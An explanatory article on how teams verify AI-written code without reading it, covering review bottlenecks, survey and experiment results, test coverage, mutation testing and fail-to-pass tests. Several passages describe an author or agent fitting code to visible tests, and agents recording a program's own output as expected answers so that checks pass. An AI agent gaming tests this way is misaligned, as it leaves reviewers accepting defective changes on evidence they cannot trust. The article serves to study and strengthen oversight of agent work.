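# How humans verify AI-generated code and agent actions without reading everything

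## What it means to accept a change on evidence

Accepting a change on evidence means approving a change to a computer program, or an action that an AI system proposes, based on checks of its effects and without reading all of it. Software teams have long used such checks alongside reading, but for a growing share of their work they now use them instead of reading, because AI systems produce code faster than the people responsible for it can read it. The checks include test results, comparisons of how a program behaves before and after the change, and limits on what the change may touch. A change can pass all of them and still be wrong, so how reliable the practice is depends on how often that happens and whether the author of the change can make it happen.

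### From an edit to merged code

Suppose a public library uses a small program to work out fines, at 20 cents for each day that a book is late. The program has a bug. When a borrower returns a book three days early, it treats the book as minus three days late and arrives at a fine of minus 60 cents, which turns up on the borrower's account as credit. The repair takes one line:

```
- return days_late * 0.20
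+ return max(0, days_late) * 0.20
```

The edit removes the line marked with a minus sign and replaces it with the line marked with a plus sign. The new line uses the larger of zero and the number of days late, so an early return counts as zero. Programmers call an edit of this kind a *change* and the list of removed and added lines a *diff*.

Before a change goes into the library's program, its author usually submits it for review as a *pull request*, with a description of what it is for. Submitting it starts automated tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected answer. One test might check that the fine is zero for a book returned three days early, and another that it is one dollar for a book returned five days late. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, the team *merges* the change into the main code that everyone works from.

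Until recently, people wrote nearly every change. A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RACER. Developers give it a well-defined chore, such as removing unused code. The agent writes the change in an isolated environment, runs verification steps and submits the result. If a reviewer comments, it revises the change and resubmits it. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of its changes were merged without human revisions.

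### Code supply and reading capacity

Code review used to keep pace with code writing. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says this was because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

At Meta, code review has not kept up with code production. Over one year, the number of lines per human-landed change rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines a month as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with a system that approves some low-risk changes without a human reviewer.

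*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the company's technology chief set the goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By the end, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to about 84%.

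The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and quality did not visibly collapse. But He and colleagues warn that such reversals are a short-term measure that misses defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Quality could decline slowly for some time without their data showing it.

The broadest evidence on the subject is Chen and Stratton (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. The two economists used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They assumed that, without the tools, early adopters would have followed much the same path as late adopters and non-adopters. In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks that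 teams closed once the code was in use, did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates ruled out a gain larger than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to review, which took longer, involved more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

A November 2026 version extends the data to August of that year and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) gives its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code rose 44% and pull requests 35.7%, while the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%. Closed tasks rose 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline. That estimate exceeds the ceiling in the August version, so the size of the gain in finished work is unsettled, but in both versions it is much smaller than the gain in code.

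Other data support this. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated how easily AI effort can replace human effort in producing software that reaches users. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution was 0.25, where zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. An elasticity this low means that adding AI effort without adding human effort increases output little. O'Reilly reported on data from 28 million workflows at CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other firms. Activity surged on the branches where developers prepare changes, while throughput on the main branch was flat or declining.

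Chen and Stratton seem to disagree with He and colleagues about what reviewers do under the load. Across the Jellyfish firms, reviewers slowed down and commented more. At the single company, the share of changes that received any comment shrank. These findings are partly compatible. Within that company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, and drew about 9% more human comments, than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. So reviewers there read a smaller share of the changes but put more work into those they read. The choice of firms may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Woodruff wrote that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, then read the November version the next day and took the claim back. But Woodruff also suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined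 than ordinary ones.

Many firms still read the code and accept the delay, so the claim that "reading cannot keep up" needs qualifying. Hiring more reviewers would not easily fix the delay, since 82.8% of the reviews in the November data came from someone who already knew the code, which a new hire does not. Developers are not keen to do more review either. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which they ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on it. Firms also have much to gain from reading less. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its present pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

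### Reading, trust, proof and evidence

A reviewer might approve the repair to the library's program on any of four grounds.

One is *reading*, in which the reviewer looks at the new line, works out what it does for early, punctual and late returns, and sees that it is right. Reading also has benefits unrelated to catching defects. Houck lists shared knowledge of the code, collective ownership of it, and the training of junior engineers. Osmani adds judging whether the change was the right one to make. For example, the library cannot decide whether to charge fines by testing the fines program. A team that stops reading has to get these benefits some other way or go without them, even if its checks catch every bug.

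A reviewer may also accept a change out of *trust in the author*, because the author's earlier changes were sound. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from people its maintainers trust. This rule shortens the review queue immediately, but it relies on the author's other changes without any check of the current one. A careful programmer can still make mistakes, and an agent's record may not carry over when its maker replaces the underlying model.

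A *formal proof* is a mathematical demonstration that code has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only one. For the library, the property might be that the fine is never below zero, whatever the number of days. A computer can check the proof, so the reviewer can rely on it without reading the code. The reviewer still has to read the property, because code can satisfy it and be wrong. For example, a program that sets every fine to zero would satisfy this property, but the library would stop collecting fines.

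*Acceptance on evidence* relies on checks of this particular change's effects, and those checks cover only some of the cases. This makes it practical, since running a program on a few hundred inputs takes little effort, but it also means a faulty change can pass. For example, another repair to the fines program could return zero when a book is exactly three days early and leave everything else alone. It would pass both of the library's tests, but a borrower who returned a book two days early would still get 40 cents of credit. Anyone who read the code would spot the special case in seconds, but someone who looked only at the test results would see the same two passes that a genuine repair would produce.

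In practice, teams mix these grounds. Osmani advises reviewers to reject any change without a statement of its purpose, the test output and proof that someone ran it. This is a sensible filter for careless submissions, but it means the author supplies the evidence, and the fines example shows why that matters.

### The argument and its premises

The case for accepting changes on evidence has four premises:

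1. People cannot read changes as fast as agents write them.
2. The available evidence separates good changes from bad ones.
3. The author of a change does not control that evidence.
4. The human's verdict follows the evidence.

If all four hold, a team that stops reading most changes lets few extra defects through and avoids the delay that reading would have caused.

Having more code than anyone can read is a reason to want a substitute for reading, but it doesn't show that tests are a good one. People often argue from volume alone that they have to rely on the tests, but a team could also merge less, which is in effect what Pi does. The figures from Meta, Jellyfish and He's company support the claim about volume quite well, but they don't support the other three premises.

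Judging whether evidence separates good changes from bad requires knowing both the share of defective changes that a check stops and the share of good changes that it stops by mistake. A check that stops nearly everything catches nearly every defect, but it is useless because it also stops nearly every good change.

Control by the author needs its own premise because a test's rates depend on the source of the changes it checks. The library's two tests might catch most honest mistakes in the fines program, since an honest mistake rarely gives the right answer for three days early and the wrong one for two days early. They catch much less when the author can see them and tries to pass them by any means. A team that measured its tests on human-written changes last year does not know how they perform on an agent's changes now.

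The last premise is that the reviewer's decision depends on the evidence. Good evidence does not help if the reviewer approves regardless of it, or lets a fluent description outweigh a failing check. It is hard to tell from approval records whether this premise holds. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of pull requests were approved with no comment, both before and after the surge. Such an approval may come from a reviewer who studied the test results, one who read every line and had nothing to add, or one who approved without checking anything.

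### Counting false acceptances

A *false acceptance* is the approval of a defective change or a harmful action. An illustrative calculation shows how the expected number of false acceptances depends on the premises.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective. Nobody reads them, and the team merges whatever passes the tests. The tests reject 80% of the defective changes and mistakenly reject 5% of the good ones, so 20 defective changes and 855 good ones pass. Of the 875 changes the team merges, 2.3% are defective, compared with 10% if it had merged everything without testing.

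Now suppose the author fits the code to the tests, as in the three-days-early trick, so that the tests stop only 30% of the defective changes. Then 70 defective changes pass, and they make up 7.6% of the 925 changes the team merges. The reviewer sees nothing wrong, because more changes pass than before and every merged change has the same green mark.

In general, let *d* be the share of changes that are defective, *s* the share of defective changes that the check stops, and *f* the share of good changes that it stops. The defective share among the changes that pass is

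*d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

Before the tests, the odds that a change is defective are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). For the honest author, this is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the odds fall to roughly 1 to 43. For the author who fits the code to the tests, it is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and the odds fall only to about 1 to 12, so a pass is very weak evidence that the change is good. When *s* equals *f*, the multiplier is 1 and a pass is no evidence at all, however many changes the check rejects.

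The share of changes that are defective before testing matters as much as the tests do. If 300 of the 1,000 changes are defective and the tests still stop 80% of them, 60 defective changes pass along with 665 good ones, so 8.3% of the accepted changes are defective. That is worse than the result of gaming in the earlier case, even though the tests work as well as before. Volume matters too. A team that triples its output, as He's company did, and keeps its rate at 2.3% goes from 20 defective merges to 60. This is one reason to be careful with that company's flat reversal rates, since the number of reversals still rises with output. Whether any of these figures is tolerable depends on how much harm a defect does, and a library can tolerate some wrong fines.

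The natural remedy is a second check. Suppose the team adds an AI reviewer that, on its own, would also stop 80% of defective changes and 5% of good ones. When the author was honest, 20 defective changes passed the tests, and the reviewer's benefit depends on how many of those it stops.

| What the second check does | Defective changes merged | Good changes merged | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
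| No second check | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Stops 16 of the 20 | 4 | about 812 | 0.5% |
| Stops 5 of the 20 | 15 | about 812 | 1.8% |
| Stops exactly the changes that the tests stop | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

In each row with a second check, that check on its own stops 80 of the 100 defective changes. Where it stops only 5 of the 20 that the tests missed, it also stops 75 of the 80 that they caught. A vendor can truthfully advertise 80% in every case, but the buyer learns almost nothing from that figure about how many defects the check will catch that the tests miss.

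The rows differ in *independence*, the degree to which a check can fail for reasons other than those that made the code fail. Say an agent misreads the library's rules as giving credit for early returns. It writes code that pays the credit, then a test that expects minus 60 cents. The test passes because the same misreading produced both. Adding a second or third AI model that reads the rules the same way would not help, because each would also approve the change.

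An independent second check also limits the damage from an author who games the tests. In that case, 70 defective changes got through. If the author cannot see the second check and it still stops 80% of the defective changes that reach it, 14 remain, and the defective share of accepted changes falls from 7.6% to 1.7%. If the author can see the check and fits the code to it too, so that it stops only 30%, 49 remain and the share is 5.7%.

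Real figures on independence are harder to find than they seem. Osmani reports a trial in which an engineer ran four AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 distinct places in the code, and for 93.4% of those places, only one reviewer raised a flag. Osmani takes this as a reason to run reviewers that differ from one another, and it may well be one. But these figures cover only what the tools flagged, and the table above needs the number of real defects that all of them missed. Measuring that requires a set of changes whose defects are already known.

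## How reviewers decide on AI-written changes

When a team accepts changes on evidence, that evidence replaces some human reading, so it has to work at least as well as the reading its reviewers would actually have done. This is a lower standard than a careful review by an expert with plenty of time. Researchers have studied actual review practice using surveys, a few experiments and review records from GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. Their results disagree in places.

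### What reading catches

Reading stops only some defective changes, and how many it stops depends on how people read them. In slides for It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a series of talks on software research, Alberto Bacchelli described an experiment in which reviewers were 175% more likely to find a bug when its file came first in the change than when it came last. The order made no difference for a second bug. Files are usually listed by name, regardless of how much harm their bugs could do.

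In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit that a reviewer can accept or reject with a single action. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code, and some of the revisions were wrong. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. So human review is less reliable on complex code, where a team would most want it.

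Reviewers also spend much of their effort on things other than bugs. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a block of changed lines, from 300 open-source projects. About half of the conversations that people started were about style, structure or clarity. When a person had written the code, another 31% opened with a request for an explanation of the change, such as why the author had removed something.

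Human reviewers in these projects also wrote 25,673 replacement edits, of which only 616 (2.4%) concerned defects. AI reviewers wrote 88,011, of which 33,019 (37.5%) concerned defects. Developers adopted 53.7% of the human defect edits and 16.7% of the AI ones, or about 330 from people and 5,500 from AI. These counts may understate how much bug-finding human reviewers do. A reviewer who spots a bug may describe it and leave the author to write the fix. Zhong and colleagues also chose projects that used AI reviewers heavily, where people may have left bug-finding to the tools. Even so, finding defects looks like a modest part of what human reviewers do.

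Human review had problems before agents arrived. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% of whom always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted. Reviewers often argued over trivial points and left serious ones unexamined.

### What reviewers report

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the most detailed account of how reviewers decide. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by an AI system.

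| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: an explanation from the person responsible | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| If in doubt: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
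| If in doubt: approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If in doubt: block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The questions about doubt concerned a part of the change that was probably not wrong but the reviewer could not verify in the time available. The most common response was to ask for targeted evidence if the code was human-written and to block the change if it was AI-written.

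The shift is large but far from universal. Half of the respondents named the same ground for approving AI-written and human-written changes, and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. Among those who changed their answer, 44 went from relying on tests to relying on their own reasoning, and six went the other way.

Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 people who described them as harder, 40.5% mentioned project context that the AI lacked, such as business rules and earlier technical decisions. In the same group, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations.

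These answers bear on whether reviewers' verdicts follow the evidence. Respondents say a passing test persuades them less when an AI wrote the code. That is sensible if the agent also wrote the test, but too strict if the test is older than the change and the agent could not edit it. The answer option about tests that cover the risky behaviour did not separate the two cases. If reviewers have to reason through every critical case themselves, they do most of the work of reading the code, which brings back the bottleneck that tests were supposed to relieve.

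For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked the same 239 people about sorting and accepting changes. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept eight types of change without further explanation, assuming each change had passed all automated checks. For low-risk cleanup, 86.2% were likely to accept a human's change and 73.6% an AI's. For security-sensitive code, only 8.4% were likely to accept a human's change and 5.4% an AI's.

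The gap was widest for *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Willingness fell from 52.3% for human authors to 19.7% for AI. This is surprising because a team can directly test whether behaviour has changed by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since only the AI question mentioned additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat these differences as upper bounds.

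These reviewers still cared about passing tests, but mostly as a condition for starting a review. Two thirds (66.5%) wanted the tests to pass before they would begin reviewing an AI-written change. Many would postpone a review for other reasons, most often a vague AI-generated description (64.9%). Only 19.2% used the same criteria for starting a review regardless of the change's author.

### Evidence ownership

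More respondents ran or inspected the tests when reviewing AI-written code (65.0%) than when reviewing human-written code (52.1%). They used the tests to investigate the change but were less willing to treat them as decisive. Rahman and colleagues explain this with the idea of *evidence ownership*, meaning that a reviewer wants someone who can say why the evidence supports the claim and will take responsibility for it.

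An agent repairing the library's fines program might submit the new line with a test for a book returned three days early and a description saying that the bug is fixed. This gives the reviewer evidence, but no person has taken responsibility for it. The person who instructed the agent could add that the library's rules give no credit for early returns, that they checked this with the front desk, and that they ran the program for one, two, three and thirty days early. The code and the agent's test would be the same, but the reviewer would now know where the expected answer came from and whom to ask about it.

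When asked which items would most help them review an AI-written change efficiently, 33.9% of respondents picked a statement that someone can explain and maintain it, and roughly 13% picked a named maintainer. For human-written changes, the shares were 16.3% and roughly 13%. If the code had difficult logic, 70.9% of respondents would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted an AI.

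Evidence ownership is an interpretation of survey answers, and Rahman and colleagues did not test whether it leads to better decisions. The person responsible can still be confidently wrong about the library's rules. But ownership addresses one weakness of acceptance on evidence, because it adds a source for the expected answer besides the agent.

All of these figures are also self-reported. The 55.2% is the share who named their own reasoning as what most often satisfies them, not the share who do that reasoning when they are busy. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast the two kinds of change. Many respondents came from well-established open-source projects, where reviewers may be stricter than average.

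### What reviewers do

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular public GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and 22.7% were reviewed only by AI. A human visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects and found almost no difference. A human visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. So the low overall figure owes a lot to the kind of project in which agents submit most of their changes, and human-written code in the shared projects mostly went without visible human review too. The record also misses anyone who read a change carefully and approved it without a comment. For these reasons, the 61.4% doesn't establish that reviewers act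 differently from what they said in the survey.

Within those projects, human-written and agent-written pull requests received different kinds of attention. Among the pull requests that received any review, 25.2% of the human-written ones were reviewed only by humans, compared with 8.1% of the agent-written ones. Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 25.9% were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests. A team that measures oversight by counting comments would include those commands, even though the people who typed them may not have evaluated the change.

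Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations, of which only 6,519 involved a person reviewing an agent's code. These had 11.8% more comments than reviews of human-written code, consistent with the extra comments that He and colleagues found at a single company. The extra comments don't necessarily reflect more scrutiny. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request but couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change in the merged code without any further exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. Part of that gap may come from unmerged pull requests, which Zhong and colleagues counted as producing no change.

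Reviewers inside companies say they read much more. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, VentureBeat). LeadDev, a media company for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

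But the same respondents described fairly shallow reading. 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. These numbers need some caution because a vendor of automated review benefits from the impression that human reviewers are struggling, though the 82% figure doesn't help the vendor. If the numbers are roughly right, many reviewers who count as reading the code already accept its details on other evidence, such as passing tests, without having decided to.

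### Experiments with labels

In the experiment with 385 participants, Singh and colleagues labelled some revisions as human and others as AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether participants accepted correct or incorrect revisions. This does not prove that labels never matter, but it is hard to reconcile with the survey, where 61.1% said that they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If reviewers are stricter with AI-written code, telling them that an AI wrote it should change their decisions.

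The different tasks may partly explain why the experiment and the survey disagree. Each participant in the experiment judged one small edit with a label attached, while survey respondents were thinking of whole pull requests, the person behind them, their tests, and perhaps how the agent's earlier changes had turned out. People can sincerely hold AI-written code to a higher standard and still fail to apply it when they have only a label to go on.

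Two smaller studies, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, did find effects. In 2020, Huang and colleagues told 37 students that a man, a woman or a machine had written each pull request, and the students accepted those attributed to the machine slightly less often. The machine was an automated repair tool that predates today's language models. In a 2024 eye-tracking laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants checked and repaired AI-generated code. Those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures, but participants did not have to decide whether to approve the code.

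*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that Tang's participants were also poor at recognising machine-written code without help, although they saw only short fragments. A reviewer who wants to be stricter with AI-written changes therefore needs them to be labelled. If nearly every change is labelled, reviewers may stop noticing the labels.

In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment studied writing code, not reviewing it, and assistants have improved so much since then that the result is no guide to the quality of today's code. However, people who use an assistant may still overestimate how secure their code is.

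### Whether people should still read code

Houck and Rachel Laycock, technology chief of the consultancy Thoughtworks, agree that people cannot read everything agents write, but they disagree about what a team loses when it stops trying.

The main argument for reading code is that review serves purposes that tests can't. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the programmer David Poll, who thinks that people exaggerate the role of finding bugs in review and that the real question is "Should this be part of my product?" Tests also don't show whether code is well designed. If an agent writes a second fines calculator alongside the first, nothing breaks today, but whoever changes the daily rate next year will have to find both. Someone at the library also has to understand the program well enough to know where to look.

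Houck would hand routine checks to AI and save human attention for this kind of judgement. In Houck's research, developers wanted AI to flag risky changes and catch security problems, but not to merge code on its own or take final responsibility.

Laycock (2026) replies in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that review provides these benefits too late, after the code is written, and that it is better to compare alternatives before building one. Junior engineers learn more from working beside an experienced colleague than from reading that colleague's finished code. Teams can agree on a design and turn its important constraints into automated checks. People would then review only fundamental changes to the architecture, sensitive security boundaries, and anything the team feels unsure about.

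Laycock is persuasive on teaching and on choosing between designs. The argument is weaker on the exceptions, because somebody has to recognise them. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. A design session also takes place before the agent writes the code, so it cannot reveal where the code departs from the design. Automated constraints catch only the departures that someone thought to forbid.

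Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether they have understood what they read. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, observes that programmers working without AI get stuck if they try to change unfamiliar code before they understand it. A reviewer of an AI-written change that passes its tests never gets stuck, so they can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis adds that people overrate their ability to explain how everyday devices such as can openers work, and that they tend to accept suggestions from automated systems without checking them, which could also make approving an agent's requests a habit. Language models make this worse by producing code that looks plausible even when it is wrong.

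Spinellis concludes that reviewers should be even more vigilant. But if reviewers cannot judge their own understanding, they also cannot judge when they have been vigilant enough, so checks that don't depend on the reviewer's confidence seem better. One such check is to rewrite part of the logic, because a reviewer who has not understood it will get stuck. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 20.5% of respondents said they do this for AI-written code, compared with 11.1% for human-written code. Rewriting is slow, so a team would have time to do it only for a few important changes.

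Another answer is to put the human effort into the specification, the statement of what the code should do. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that development with agents needs a specification detailed enough to check whether the code is correct. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* goes further. It accepts that agents inspect code better than a tired person skimming a large diff, and that mandatory human approval is over. In its view, people still have to write the specification and take responsibility for it.

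This would help with the library's early returns, where one written sentence about credit would have settled the expected answer. But much of what makes a change right is not written down anywhere, and this kind of missing context was the most common reason Rahman's respondents gave for finding AI-written changes harder to approve. If the library has always waived fines for schoolchildren in August but nobody recorded it, a specification based on the written rules will omit the waiver, and so will every test based on that specification. A librarian who reads the change might notice that the waiver is missing.

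## What a passing test shows

A test consists of an input, an execution of the code on that input, and an *oracle*, which determines what output counts as correct. The oracle is a small piece of specification, because someone or something has to decide which answer to expect. In the library's test for early returns, the input is a book returned three days early, the execution is one run of the fines program, and the oracle is the expected fine of zero. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected answer for that input. The expected answer may still be wrong, and the program may still fail on other inputs.

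The expected answer can come from a librarian who knows the rules, from a calculation by hand, or from the old version of the program. An agent can also run the new code and record its output as the expected answer, but then the test passes even if the code is wrong. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models often recorded what the code did instead of what it should do, and fewer than half of their expected answers were accurate.

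### Coverage

Suppose the library decides that no fine may exceed 10 dollars. At 20 cents a day, a borrower reaches that limit after 50 days. An agent submits this version:

```
def fine(days_late):
    if days_late > 60:
        return 10.00
    return max(0, days_late) * 0.20
```

The agent has written 60 where it needed 50, so a borrower who is 51 to 60 days late pays between $10.20 and $12.00.

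*Line coverage* is the share of lines that the tests execute. *Branch coverage* is the share of possible decision outcomes that they execute. A test for a book five days late runs two of the three lines inside the function (the `if` line and the last line) and one of the two outcomes of the `if`. A test for a book 100 days late runs the remaining line and the other outcome. Both tests pass and together they reach 100% on both measures, but neither reveals the fault.

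These tests would also miss the library's original bug, the negative fine for early returns. That bug was in the calculation on the last line, which the five-day test already runs. Even the strictest coverage criterion in aviation certification would require no more tests, because the function has a single decision with a single condition.

Coverage also does not depend on the oracle. If someone deleted the expected answers from both tests, coverage would stay at 100%. Low coverage is more informative, because a line that no test runs is certainly untested. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in merged Java pull requests that changed both the tests and the production code, meaning the code that users run. In a typical project, tests ran 51.3% of the new production lines when an agent had taken part and 48.1% when only people had, a difference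 that was not statistically significant. In both groups, about half of the new lines were merged without any test running them.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* plants faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) counts a mutant as killed if a test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

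Suppose the library has three tests for the new function: three days early costs nothing, five days late costs one dollar, and 100 days late costs ten dollars. A tool might try these seven alterations:

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Return 11.00 instead of 10.00 | Killed: 100 days late costs $11 |
| Charge 1.20 a day instead of 0.20 | Killed: five days late costs $6 |
| Divide by 0.20 instead of multiplying | Killed: five days late costs $25 |
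| Use `max(1, days_late)` | Killed: three days early costs 20 cents |
| Replace "more than 60" with "less than 60" | Killed: five days late costs $10 |
| Replace "more than 60" with "60 or more" | Survives |
| Replace 60 with 61 | Survives |

The tests kill five of the seven mutants, a score of 71%. Both surviving mutants involve the day the limit takes effect, which is where the fault is. To kill them, someone has to write tests for 60 and 61 days late and decide what result each should expect. If they look up the library's rule, they will expect ten dollars for 60 days, and the test will expose the fault.

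If they copy the program's output instead, the expected values will be $12 for 60 days and $10 for 61. The tests will then kill all seven mutants and score 100%, but the fault will remain, and the new test will fail when someone fixes it. A mutation score therefore measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

Some mutants behave like the original on every input, so no test can kill them, and *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) leaves them out of the score. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports the share of all usable mutants that the tests kill and the share they kill among the mutants they reach. If only the overall share is low, the tests don't run enough of the code. If both are low, the tests run the code but check too little of what it does.

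Agents can write valid tests that still miss many faults. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote test suites from specifications. Most scored between 88% and 96% on test validity, but their mutation scores, which measure the share of planted faults the tests catch, ranged from 38% to 56%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 55.5%, and averaged 37 minutes and $10.56 per task. All the others scored below 40%.

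*SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example of this. GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document management program. Its test used a case in which the function had already processed every message and had nothing left to do, and checked that the function returned zero and made no further calls. When the benchmark replaced the function's whole body with an instruction to return zero, the test still passed. The library's early-return test has the same weakness, because a program that never charges anyone would pass it. Agents in *SWE Atlas* usually tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged.

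People don't necessarily write better tests than language models do. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* found that tests written by Claude were no weaker than human-written ones. It also cites a comparison on real Python bugs, in which a language model's tests detected 69% of the bugs and the projects' existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The model had an advantage in that comparison because it had seen the bug report and the fix, while the people had written their tests without knowing about the bug.

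Planted faults are also an imperfect stand-in for real ones. Larger test suites tend to kill more mutants and find more real faults. Once researchers account for suite size, the same paper notes, the link between mutation scores and detection of real faults becomes much weaker. Surviving mutants are therefore more useful for finding missing tests than the overall score is for judging the suite.

### Fail-to-pass tests

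A *fail-to-pass test* fails on the old code and passes on the new, so it detects the change. The library's test for a book returned three days early is an example, because the old program gave a fee of minus 60 cents. The test for a book returned five days late passes on both versions. It checks that the repair preserved existing behaviour, but it would also pass if the agent had repaired nothing.

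A test file in a pull request may not test the change. For *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had two people label 25 pull requests by whether the evidence in them matched the work. Their agreement was 0.154, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. Running a test on the code before and after the change partly shows whether it tests the change, without relying on anyone's judgement.

*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) cites a survey of 160 popular GitHub projects in which, on average, 63% of the merged pull requests that changed production code touched no test file. The paper's system, also called ADAPT, is an agent that writes the missing tests. It reads the change, writes candidate tests and submits them to a tool that runs each one on the code before and after the change. If no candidate passes on the new code, the tool prompts the agent to produce one that does. If the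 candidates pass on both versions, it prompts the agent to make them more specific. Once a test succeeds, the tool lists the changed lines that the successful tests have not yet run.

Haratian and colleagues tried ADAPT on 426 past changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects. With GPT-4o, it produced at least one fail-to-pass test for 62.0% of the changes, compared with 35.4% for an earlier system using the same model. With GPT-5 mini, it did so for 89.9%, at about four cents per change. Both models are old, so finding a test that detects a change is now cheap.

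Of the 6,713 candidate tests that the two models submitted, only 992 (14.8%) were fail-to-pass, meaning they failed on the old code and passed on the new. The filter removed the rest. A reviewer who receives an agent's tests without this check has no assurance that any of them would have failed before the change.

ADAPT treats the new code as the specification, so its tests show that behaviour changed, but not that it changed correctly. Suppose the agent had mistakenly capped the library's fines at $1. ADAPT could write a test that expects a $1 fine for a book 100 days late. The test would fail on the old code, which charges $20, and pass on the new code.

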